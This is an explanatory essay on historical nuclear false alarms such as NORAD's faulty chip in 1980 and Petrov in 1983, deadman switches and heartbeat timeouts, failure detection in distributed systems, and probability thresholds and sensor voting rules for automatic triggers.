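| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert, 33 minutes after the first false display. |

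According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing. The numbers changed in a way that no real attack would produce, and they differed between posts. The data also showed 220 missiles as having already landed, which was particularly easy to check.

The response continued for a quarter of an hour after the last false display. Hart and Goldwater say that the duty officer called the higher conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that conference automatically set airborne command posts moving, so one took off in the Pacific eight minutes after the false signal had gone. A second one, reserved for the president, had already taxied into position near Washington, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, circulated two days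 later, but it did not take off.

The fault lay in the equipment that passed NORAD's results to the other posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD continuously sent those posts a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so the officers there saw no missiles. They also could not see what their equipment was sending to the other posts.

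NORAD put its computers back into the configuration of 3 June to find the fault. Engineers had also installed a program to catch the error if it recurred. It recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the program failed to stop it. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the display in Maryland showed 2,020. Two minutes later the bomber crews were starting their engines again. NORAD reported after three and a half minutes that there was no attack, and the display conference ended half a minute after that. The false indications continued for another ten minutes, and SAC kept its crews on alert until 17 June.

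The chip may not be the whole explanation. Random 2s can turn zeros into 200 or 2,020, but not into 9,000 or 6. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces Brown's July memo to Carter, who wrote an exclamation mark beside the statement that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

NORAD made changes before it had a complete explanation. It moved to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software, gave the test message a format that nobody could mistake for an attack warning, and installed a display of its own outgoing messages. The command posts kept a telephone line open between them at all times. SAC also changed its rule for alerting the bombers. Previously, any indication of an attack was enough, but now, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.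 In Budura's version, SAC would wait until NORAD reported at least medium confidence or the sensors showed something. On 3 June the sensor readings had been on the same boards as the false numbers, and according to Brown's memo, the duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. SAC had started the engines anyway, a precaution it took even when it knew the data were ambiguous.

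### The moon, a test program and an unexplained track

In an earlier American false alarm, on 5 October 1960, the rising moon caused a radar at Thule in Greenland to report a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent (Wright 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). A radar system calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses, so the computer can match the echo to a later pulse and place the object much closer than it is.

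The Thule radar had been in service for four days. Ray writes in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, that the original requirement called for it to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. The plan also included a second type of radar, partly to reduce false alarms, but a spending limit had delayed it, and workers at Thule did not finish one until July 1961. Within weeks of the false alarm, scientists found a reliable way to keep the moon from causing another.

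Accounts of how the officers recognised this alarm as false are poor. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling, says that a senior NORAD officer noticed that the computer could not predict where the missiles would land, and that there were far more of them than the four the Soviet Union was thought to own. Both clues are plausible. The same account adds that sister radars in Alaska and England could not confirm the attack, but Ray's dates show that the Alaskan radar was not working until March 1961 and the English one came later still, so the lack of confirmation was not evidence of a false alarm. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a Danish peace chronology, repeats a version in which crews fuelled missiles and twenty minutes passed before anyone realised the alarm was false. Wright notes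 that other sources describe people calmly checking the system.

The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked much more like a real attack. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet strike, and the simulated data entered the live warning system. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that displays at several posts simultaneously showed a strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos. The agreement between posts was little evidence that the system was working, because they were all receiving the same data from NORAD.

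Brown told Carter, in an explanation that Odom forwarded through the White House (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979), that officers at SAC and the Pentagon found inconsistencies within 60 seconds. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on the NORAD display. The officers ruled the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the ruling took eight minutes and that the test data ran for three.

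By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Brown wrote that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that missile crews went to the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown was writing within two weeks of the incident and could ask the commands involved, though he also wanted to reassure the president. Before the incident, NORAD had requested a separate computer for testing and been refused for lack of funds. Afterwards it got a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

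Two lesser-known alarms started with the sensors. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant. One of three West Coast radars had reported, with "high confidence", that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) writes in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer considered a further call that would have brought in Brzezinski and Brown, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing without one. Odom found it "chilling" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

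Nobody knows for certain what that radar detected. Hart and Goldwater attribute the alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit, but Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, had reported two days after the alarm that further investigation made this look less likely and that the cause might never be known.

In March 1980, Soviet forces fired several real missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of their training. One missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the conference lasted five minutes and ended when the officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Union's Pacific coast.

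### Petrov's five missiles and the Norwegian rocket

The account of the best-known Soviet false alarm comes largely from the memory of one man, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at the control centre for the Soviet warning satellites when the computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable. About five minutes after the first alarm, Petrov told his superiors that it was false. He later said that he did not believe anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he distrusted the new satellite system. Investigators concluded that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket motors.

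Petrov also said that the ground radars had shown nothing. This was probably weak evidence of a false alarm. By Korobushin's timings, satellites would detect missiles 30 minutes before impact and radars would track them only from 14 minutes before, so the radars would have shown nothing for the first 16 minutes even in a real attack. Petrov therefore had to decide without radar as an independent check, relying on his judgement of how Americans would behave.

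Petrov was not the only safeguard, because Soviet commanders waited for radar confirmation. Radar would probably have shown the alarm to be false a quarter of an hour later, even if he had passed it on as genuine. Those minutes might still have been dangerous, because relations with Washington were very bad and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators correctly detected a large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. It was bigger than their earlier rockets, and its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile could have been meant to explode at high altitude and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the message did not reach the radar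 crews.

The warning reached Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects Russia's president to the nuclear command, for the first time. In the usual account, officers took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic. How seriously Russian commanders took the warning remains uncertain, since Yeltsin's remark may have been partly political.

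| Alarm | What caused it | How long it lasted | What exposed it | Preparations that had begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | Radar echo from the moon | Unclear; one weak source gives 20 minutes | Probably the missing impact points and the number of missiles | Higher alert at NORAD; accounts of the rest conflict |
| 3 October 1979 | Unexplained radar track | A few minutes | No second radar saw it, and nothing landed | A threat assessment conference |
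| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data | About 3 minutes, and 6 to 8 to rule it false | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Fighters and the president's command post took off |
| 14–15 March 1980 | Real Soviet training launches | About 5 minutes | The missiles landed in Kamchatka | SAC raised its readiness, and the president's command post began to taxi |
| 28 May 1980 | Faulty chip | 6 seconds | The displays cleared | None |
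| 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip | About 18 minutes, with gaps | The sensors showed nothing, and the numbers made no sense | Bomber engines started, and one airborne command post took off |
| 6 June 1980 | Faulty chip | 14 minutes | The sensors showed nothing | Bomber engines started |
| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | About 5 minutes until Petrov rejected it | Too few missiles for a real attack | None reliably documented |
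| 25 January 1995 | Research rocket | About 8 minutes until officers ruled it out | Its path led away from Russia | Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase activated |

### What gave the errors away

The most dependable check was data from separate sensors. In November 1979 and June 1980, satellite and radar data contradicted the displays almost at once. This check worked because the data reached the command posts without passing through the faulty computer or chip. An automatic launcher that relied only on NORAD's processed output would have registered a mass attack in November 1979 and again on both days in June. If it had also required direct detection by satellite and radar, it would have registered no attack on any of those dates.

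A second sensor helps less when the first has detected something real. In March 1980 and January 1995, rockets were in flight, and any working sensor within range could have confirmed them. The mistake, or possible mistake, was about where they were going and why, and observers had to track them for longer to settle that. A missing confirmation can also mislead if the second sensor could not have seen a real attack, as with the unbuilt Alaskan radar in 1960.

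Implausible patterns helped expose the false alarms of June 1980, when the number of missiles reported changed at random, and of 1983, when it seemed too small for a real attack. But this check fails when an error looks realistic, and the test data of November 1979 were designed to imitate an attack. Petrov's reasoning in 1983 also had a weakness, because a handful of missiles aimed at Moscow might have been an attempt to kill the leadership before it could respond, the kind of attack that Perimeter's designers worried about. An enemy who knew that the other side dismissed small attacks would have a reason to start with one.

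A short wait would have exposed only some of these errors. A rule that ignored any signal shorter than ten seconds would have screened out the false alarm of 28 May, and a four-minute wait would have outlasted the test data of November 1979, if they did run for only three minutes. But on 3 June the false displays came and went over 18 minutes, which is more than half the flight time of an intercontinental missile and long enough for a missile from a nearby submarine to land. On 6 June they continued for ten minutes after NORAD had ruled them false. Waiting a few minutes would not have removed the false signal from the moon either.

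In October 1979 and March 1980, the passage of time also helped expose the false alarms, because the warnings predicted where and when a missile would land and officers could check whether one did. Like the explosions that Perimeter waits for, this evidence arrives only when it is too late to act on the warning.

### How close these alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war in June 1980. Starting the engines protected the bombers from destruction on the ground, and senior civilians and officers would have had to take many more steps before sending them to attack. In a State Department memo, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) compared the computer to a burglar alarm, which has no part in deciding on retaliation. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) advised Carter that there was "no chance" that anyone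 would take an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. More recently, a contributor to the defence website Warrior Maven called the claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated", partly because no president ever had to join a conference.

Critics mostly accept this account but argue about what might have happened in worse circumstances. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, points out that a false alarm might have coincided with real Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Nervous officers might then have launched the bombers, or worse. Sagan also thinks that defence officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that parts of the command system were badly designed. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that safeguards had weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans began to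 include the option of launching under attack, before anyone had confirmed that warheads had exploded.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* grants that the checks are "pretty good", because there have been many such incidents and no war, but adds that a policy of launching quickly leaves little time to use them. The Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for disarmament, attributes the absence of war to luck. GAO's auditors wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", a weaker claim than nearly causing a war and easier to defend. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger".

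A week before Brown wrote that there was no chance of an irretrievable action, he told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his trust in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He placed his trust instead in the people who read the displays. He also wanted the repairs to attract as little publicity as possible.

One false alarm may have come much closer to reaching the president. Robert Gates, a former member of Carter's national security staff, writes in a memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. By his account, Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other systems showed no launches. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) adds that Brzezinski meant to recommend immediate nuclear retaliation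 and, like many writers, dates the calls to 9 November 1979.

June 1980 fits the story better than November. The alarm of 3 June began at 2:25 in the morning, and the faulty chip produced numbers full of 2s, whereas the screens in November showed 1,400 missiles. Odom also listened to the conference call on 3 June. However, Gates's mention of exercise tapes points to November, so he may have combined two incidents. Neither date explains why Brzezinski, in the story, believes in an all-out attack until almost the last moment, when official accounts say that the command posts doubted the data within minutes. The doubts may have taken longer to reach the White House than the numbers did.

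Hart and Goldwater have the stronger argument about June 1980, because the officers had direct evidence against an attack from the first minute and used it. The alarm of 3 October 1979 is more worrying, because a sensor reported a launch with high confidence and there were only a few minutes to respond. But it reported a single missile heading for the open sea, which would have been weak grounds for starting a war. We can't tell from these cases how the same officers would have judged the same screens during a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis.

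### What the record leaves out

Somebody caught every false alarm in this record. An uncaught one might have led to a war that left few people to investigate it, so the absence of such a case proves less than it seems to. Officers could reject false warnings, but the record contains no real attack, so we cannot tell from it whether they would have accepted a true warning in time. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a genuine attack that began with a burst of stray data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would cause people to ignore a real one.

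The count of false alarms is incomplete. The public did not learn of the six-second episode of 28 May until 2012, and false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis remained almost unknown for many years. A few documents mention others. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, records a threat assessment conference in June 1978 that lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake at one radar. Sources also disagree about 6 June 1980. GAO lists it as a threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says that the alarm stayed below that level.

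The reported length of an alarm depends on who timed it and what they timed. Bartholomew's memo gives about three minutes for each of the June alarms. Brown, who counted until the bomber crews stood down, gives 33 and 17 minutes. Budura's times for the false displays fall in between. A designer who used the shortest figures would badly underestimate how long a false signal can last.

Russia has published much less than the United States about its own false alarms, and the American files still have gaps. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memo of 14 June about the new warning procedures, became public in January 2025, but the procedures themselves were still secret. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reported that NORAD had addressed the causes of the earlier alarms but that false events "have not stopped". The Nautilus Institute (2026) interprets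 a current US Strategic Command instruction as allowing some risk of false warnings to forces in a regional war in exchange for more time to respond.

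## Treating silence as a signal

A deadman switch acts when an expected message fails to arrive, whereas the false alarms in missile warning began with data that should not have been on the screen. Engineers call the expected message a heartbeat when it is sent regularly. The timeout is the longest silence they will accept before the switch acts.

Silence can mean that the sender is dead, asleep, cut off or just slow, and the receiver cannot distinguish between these until another message arrives. A missing message also has no content to check, whereas officers in June 1980 could reject missile counts that made no sense.

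### The train driver's handle

On many trains the driver must keep pressing a handle or pedal. In one mechanism described by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, this pressure holds a valve closed. If the driver lets go, the valve opens, air escapes from the brake pipe and the brakes come on.

A dead man's pedal is meant to stop the train when the driver can no longer drive, but it detects only a lack of pressure. In January 2003, near Waterfall, south of Sydney, a driver had a fatal heart attack and his slumped body kept the pedal down, so the train ran on and derailed. The World Socialist Web Site (2004), a partisan outlet reporting the findings of the official inquiry, says that at least three expert reports between 1992 and 1996 had warned that an unconscious driver's leg could hold the pedal down. The reports recommended a backup, but the railway did not fit one. *The Waterfall train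 accident* (McIntosh and Edkins, 2007) also lists the pedal's poor design among the causes, along with fatigue management and the working culture of drivers and guards.

The backup was a vigilance device. A buzzer sounds every minute or so, and the driver must move a control, or release the pedal and press it again. If the driver does neither, the emergency brake comes on. A resting leg can hold the pedal down, but it can't respond to the buzzer. A train at 100 km/h still covers about 1.7 kilometres in the minute or so between buzzers. ATSB's *Insufficient brake application contributes to buffer stop collision* describes a driver who may have fainted while entering a siding. Emergency braking began about 1.5 seconds before the train hit the buffers.

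A false trip on a train usually causes a few minutes' delay and perhaps a fall for a standing passenger. These harms are minor enough to justify a short timeout, even if nearly every trip is false. Real rescues seem to be rare. A Manhattan borough historian knew of at least three in New York, in 1927, 1940 and 2010.

A false trip annoys people even when it does little harm, and some of them disable the switch. Boat owners sometimes clip the kill cord, which should stop the engine if they fall overboard, to the boat instead of to themselves, and people have died as a result. In some situations, stopping isn't safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so some light aircraft respond to a pilot's silence by descending to where there is more oxygen, and a few can land themselves.

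### Switches that release or destroy something

Other deadman switches publish files, send messages or erase data. In a common arrangement, the owner distributes encrypted files in advance and sets a program to release the key if the owner stops checking in. The program might act after seven days without a login, after an unanswered automatic email, or when the owner's phone has not moved for some time.

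These checks are weak because a check-in email mostly tests whether the owner is reading email, and somebody in hospital or a police cell may not be. Anyone who can block the replies can also set off the switch, and the owner can't take the key back once it is public.

Google's Inactive Account Manager can share an account's data with a person the owner has chosen, but it has more safeguards. It waits three months by default, counts several kinds of activity as evidence that the owner is still there, and contacts the owner before the period ends. The owner can also have Google delete the account, which makes the long wait and the warning more important.

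The sealed orders on British missile submarines depend on a more elaborate check. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine. According to Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026), a crew opens its letter only after establishing that somebody has attacked Britain and that no orders are coming. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* adds that the letter is in a safe inside another safe, and that the crew runs a series of checks before opening it, including listening for radio transmissions.

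The rule was once much simpler. According to *Letters of last resort* on Kris Yotam's wiki, in 1983 the commander of one of the older Polaris submarines was to open the sealed letter after either an evident nuclear attack on Britain or four hours without British naval communications.

Later accounts describe a longer process. Arms Control Wonk (2007) quotes the historian Peter Hennessy as saying that one of the very last tests is to check, over several days, whether *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4, has gone off the air. This is a sensible second channel because a fault in the navy's transmitters would not take the BBC off the air. Forces News repeats a report that submarines briefly went on nuclear alert in 2004 when Radio 4 was off the air for 15 minutes. That is hard to reconcile with a test lasting days, so either the report is wrong or the "alert" was only crews starting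 their checks.

A mistaken conclusion drawn from silence would lead the commander to read the letter, but it would not by itself launch a missile. The letter may tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement or to put the submarine under an ally's command.

### Why no timeout is fully reliable

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in networks, where one machine must tell whether another has crashed. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if even one machine in a network may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the others will ever agree on a value by exchanging messages. Their proof assumes no known limit on how long a message or a computation may take. Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* traces such results to the difficulty of telling whether a process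 (a running program) has crashed or is only "very slow".

The reason a timeout can't settle this is simple. Suppose machine A declares machine B dead after *T* seconds of silence, and consider two possibilities:

1. B has crashed and will never send anything again.
2. B is working, but the network delays its messages by more than *T* seconds.

A has received nothing whether B has crashed or B's message is delayed, so it must reach the same conclusion in both cases. If it declares B dead, it is wrong when the message is only delayed. A larger *T* doesn't help, because the delay could be larger still, and if A waits forever, it never detects a real crash.

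Silence can prove that B has stopped if delays have a known limit. Suppose B sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, never pauses, and uses a network that delivers every message within 2 seconds. Consecutive heartbeats then arrive at most 12 seconds apart, so a longer gap proves that B has stopped. Neither the internet nor a person who has promised to check in every day guarantees such a limit.

Chandra and Toueg accepted a detector that makes mistakes. Each machine keeps a list of the machines it suspects have crashed, and can remove any that turn out to be working. They showed that the machines can still reach agreement if most of them keep working, the detectors eventually suspect every crashed machine, and the detectors eventually and permanently stop suspecting at least one working machine. Wrong suspicions may delay agreement but never cause two machines to settle on different values. A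 switch that publishes files at the first suspicion has no protection against a wrong suspicion.

### Heartbeats, second routes and leases

Designers rarely make a system act on one missed heartbeat. They have it wait for several in a row, because networks often lose single messages. This handles brief faults but not lasting ones such as a broken cable.

If a broken cable causes the silence, the system should send a query by another route. Many spacecraft carry a timer that any valid command from Earth resets. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft works through a fixed sequence of changes, such as switching to a backup receiver, until it receives a command again, rather than acting as if its operators had gone. Voyager 2 recovered from a receiver failure this way.

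With a lease, a computer doesn't need to know why another is silent. One computer grants another the right to do something, such as change a file, for a limited time, and the holder must renew the lease before it ends. If no renewal gets through in time, the holder stops using the right, and the granter can then give it to another machine. A holder that has crashed isn't changing the file, and one that is only cut off has stopped because its own clock shows that the lease has ended.

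The two clocks have to agree closely. If they can drift apart by at most one second during a 60-second lease, the granter should wait 61 seconds. A holder might also freeze halfway through a change and resume after its lease has ended. To prevent damage, the storage system can number the leases and reject any change that carries an old number.

### What three missed check-ins show

Suppose a deadman switch asks its owner to check in once a day, and the owner innocently misses 2% of the check-ins. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing three particular days in a row is

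0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008, or 8 in a million.

If *p* is the chance of a miss, the average number of check-ins before three misses in a row is 1/*p* + 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³. For daily check-ins with *p* = 0.02, that is 50 + 2,500 + 125,000 = 127,550 days, or about 349 years. One person could reasonably accept that. But with the same miss rate and rule, a data centre with 1,000 machines, each sending a heartbeat every ten seconds, would have about 68 false trips a day.

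The larger problem is that, in practice, misses often share a cause. If the owner spends a week in hospital without a phone, the first missed check-in makes the second and third almost certain. Requiring five misses instead of three would raise the average time between chance trips from 349 years to more than 870,000, but the week in hospital would still set off the switch. In the data centre, one failed network device could silence all 1,000 machines at once, so if they all go silent together, the monitor should check its own connection first.

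The rarity of the trigger condition also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner has a 1 in 200 chance of dying in a given year and a 1 in 10 chance of being out of reach for at least three days. Chance misses add another 0.3% a year. Each year, the switch then has about a 10.3% chance of going off for an innocent reason and a 0.5% chance of going off because the owner has died, so death would account for fewer than one in twenty activations.

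If the program first asked a friend who could explain nine out of ten innocent absences, the chance of an innocent trip would fall to about 1% a year. The switch would still publish the files by mistake about twice as often as after a death. A longer wait would also help, since few hospital stays last for months.

### The lost lines of November 1961

In November 1961, SAC, the American bomber command, had minutes to interpret a silence of this kind. The earliest detailed account is Fryklund's *4-Minute Nightmare* (1962), published on the front page of the *Washington Star* a few months later. It gives no exact date, but the Union of Concerned Scientists and Chiles's *DEFCON Diaries* (2014) both give 24 November.

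At about 5 a.m. during the Berlin crisis, lights at SAC's headquarters indicated that something had gone wrong with the radar stations that watched for missiles coming over the Arctic. Destroying those stations would have been a logical first move in an attack. The officers tried to call the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too. Duplicate and triplicate circuits were supposed to make it impossible to lose both at once.

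SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, ordered the bombers on alert to taxi to their runways and be ready to take off. Contact returned after just over four minutes, and the radars were undamaged. SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution, but none took off.

Fryklund reports that the backup lines all ran through a single point, where the fault occurred. The Pentagon would not disclose the exact cause. The Union of Concerned Scientists, citing Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, blames a single AT&T switch in Colorado and says AT&T had wrongly assured the government that it had provided redundant circuits. Chiles blames a telephone technician's mistake at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs. The two explanations may describe the same failure, since both involve one piece of telephone equipment in Colorado.

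Some versions exaggerate the number of sites that went silent. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* says SAC lost contact with three warning sites, but Ray's official history shows that the third site, in England, did not begin operating until September 1963. Fryklund correctly gives the number as two.

According to Ray's description of the cables, Thule in Greenland had two main routes south, one by undersea cable and the other by radio via Baffin Island, and the Alaskan site had two of its own. All four ended at Colorado Springs, which passed the data on to SAC. The routes were separate for thousands of miles, but one failure near Colorado Springs could cut off the radars and the headquarters together.

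SAC's officers were alarmed because two silences at once seemed too unlikely to be an accident. Suppose each link was down for one minute in every thousand. Two independent links would be down together for about half a minute a year, but if a switch they shared caused every failure, they would be down together for almost nine hours a year. The second silence was therefore much weaker evidence against an accident than the officers thought.

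Accounts of how SAC learned the truth also differ. In Fryklund's version, the lines came back. The Union of Concerned Scientists says an American bomber circling over Thule made contact with the radar station, and Chiles says SAC used short-wave radio. The bomber account is plausible, because Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* describes a mission that kept an aircraft above Thule to watch the base and its radar. The United States had not told Denmark, which governed Greenland, about those flights, so the Pentagon had a reason to leave the bomber out of the story it gave a newspaper in 1962.

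### An alarm that did not depend on silence

Nine months after the failure, the US Air Force had a system that could distinguish a broken line from a nuclear explosion. Western Union, the telegraph company, had been working on this system, called the Bomb Alarm System, since 1959. An official NORAD history says it began operating on 1 September 1962, with sensors at 98 places in the continental United States and at the radar sites in Greenland and Alaska. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm* says it was meant partly to help avoid launching missiles by mistake.

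Computers Are Bad's *Bomb Alarm System* (2022) explains the design. Three sensors stood around each target, about eleven miles from the centre, and each sent a steady tone to a nearby station. The display distinguished three conditions:

| Light | What the station received | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The steady tone | The sensor was working, and it had detected no explosion |
| Yellow | No tone | The sensor or its line had failed, for an unknown reason |
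| Red | Two different tones, one second each | The sensor had detected the double flash of a nuclear explosion |

A sensor eleven miles from an explosion had time to send its two-second alarm before the blast reached it. An attack therefore produced its own message, and silence meant only that something needed checking. The system could also locate a break in the line. The control centre polled every station every couple of minutes, and any station that received no poll for two and a half minutes sent a report unprompted. If only the stations beyond a certain point sent these reports, the break was just before that point.

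The three sensors around a target reported to three different control centres, so the loss of one centre would not silence them all. According to Chiles, the alarm falsely indicated nuclear explosions in Arizona and South Carolina during the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States. Replacing silence with a positive signal removes one ambiguity, but the equipment can still send a false message.

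### Rules for silent triggers

Wherever possible, silence should stop an action or leave things as they are. SAC applied this rule to its bombers. Fryklund writes that even if Power had sent them off in 1961, they would have turned back unless they received a further order to proceed, so they would also have returned if the radio link had broken.

The system should warn the sender before time runs out, in a way that a living sender is likely to notice. A buzzer works for a train driver who is awake in the cab. Someone who checks in by email needs days of notice, and the warning should also go by telephone or to a friend in case the email doesn't arrive.

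Before acting on continued silence, the system should try a second channel. Its designer should trace both channels from end to end to make sure they share no parts. Regular tests of the channels also help. Operators of the Bomb Alarm System, for example, could test the whole path from a sensor to the control centre by setting off flash bulbs inside the sensor and checking whether the red alarm arrived.

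A late sign of life should cancel the action at any time before the commit point, and the cancellation needs its own route. In October 2010, a launch centre in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for nearly an hour because of a badly installed circuit card. The missiles correctly did not launch, but Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, pointed out that the underground launch centres had lost the ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch.

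## Setting the threshold and combining sensors

A train's emergency brake can act on weak evidence, because a needless stop delays passengers by a few minutes, while a missed one can kill people. A missile launch needs much stronger evidence. A short formula gives how strong the evidence must be, based on how the losses from acting needlessly and failing to act compare.

### The threshold for acting

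Let *p* be the probability that the trigger condition is real, given everything the system has measured. L_false is the loss from a false trip, compared with correctly doing nothing. L_miss is the loss from a missed trip, compared with correctly acting.

Acting is a mistake only if the condition is absent, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × L_false. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the condition is present, so its expected loss is *p* × L_miss. The system should act when

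*p* × L_miss > (1 − *p*) × L_false

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

*p* > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false trip is 100 times worse, *p* must exceed 100/101, or about 99%. If a missed trip is 100 times worse, the threshold is just under 1%, and the system should act even when it will be wrong 98 times out of 100. The rule is simpler when stated as odds, which must exceed L_false / L_miss, or 100 to 1 when a false trip is 100 times worse.

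L_false is easy to underestimate. In an industrial plant, the obvious loss is production, but Lundteigen and Rausand also list stress on equipment from stopping and restarting, a higher risk of accidents during start-up, and lost confidence in the system. Counting only lost production would make the threshold too low.

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease, but they can also order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) therefore derives two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats if it is above the upper one, and tests first if it is in between. An automatic system can also use two thresholds if it has time to gather more evidence before acting.

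### Why rare conditions are hard to confirm

The probability *p* depends on how common the condition is as well as on how good the sensors are. The American missile-warning counts for 1979 and early 1980 average 98 conferences a year about possible threats. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack happens once in 1,000 years and always leads to such a conference. The odds that any one conference concerns a real attack would then be about 1 to 98,000, because those 1,000 years would also include about 98,000 conferences about false alarms.

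Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much another sensor helps. It multiplies the odds of an attack by the chance of the new reading if the attack is real, divided by the chance of that reading if it is not. If each additional sensor always detects a real attack and wrongly agrees with one in 1,000 false alarms, each agreement multiplies the odds by 1,000.

| Evidence | Odds that the attack is real | Probability |
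|---|---|---|
| The conference alone | 1 to 98,000 | 0.001% |
| A second, independent sensor agrees | 1 to 98 | 1% |
| A third agrees | About 10 to 1 | 91% |
| A fourth agrees | About 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% |

Even if each sensor is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, an alarm is still false 99 times out of 100 after one sensor agrees with it, and about one time in eleven after a second does. If a false launch is 100 times worse than a missed one, agreement among all three sources (the original alarm and the two sensors) is still not enough to justify launching.

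Bayes' rule also applies when a sensor detects nothing. If a radar would detect 99 out of 100 real attacks and its screen is blank, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 100. This is why the sensors that detected nothing in June 1980 were such good evidence against an attack.

The starting odds change with events. Suppose a severe crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000 per week. With about two conferences a week, each starts at odds of roughly 1 to 1,900, and agreement from a second and third sensor brings the probability of an attack to 99.8%. Officers who judged the danger correctly would be right to take such an alarm more seriously. But the sensors would be no more reliable than before, so if the officers had overestimated the danger, the same false alarm they would reject in a quiet year could pass the threshold.

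### Voting rules

Most industrial safety systems do not calculate a probability when a signal arrives. Their designers choose a voting rule in advance, such as "act if two of the three sensors signal". Let *f* be the chance that one sensor signals falsely and *m* the chance that it misses a real event. If the sensors fail independently, the chances for the whole system are:

| Rule | False trip | If *f* = 1% | Missed trip | If *m* = 1% |
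|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | *f* | 1% | *m* | 1% |
| One of two | 2*f* − *f*² | 1.99% | *m*² | 0.01% |
| Two of two | *f*² | 0.01% | 2*m* − *m*² | 1.99% |
| Two of three | 3*f*² − 2*f*³ | 0.03% | 3*m*² − 2*m*³ | 0.03% |

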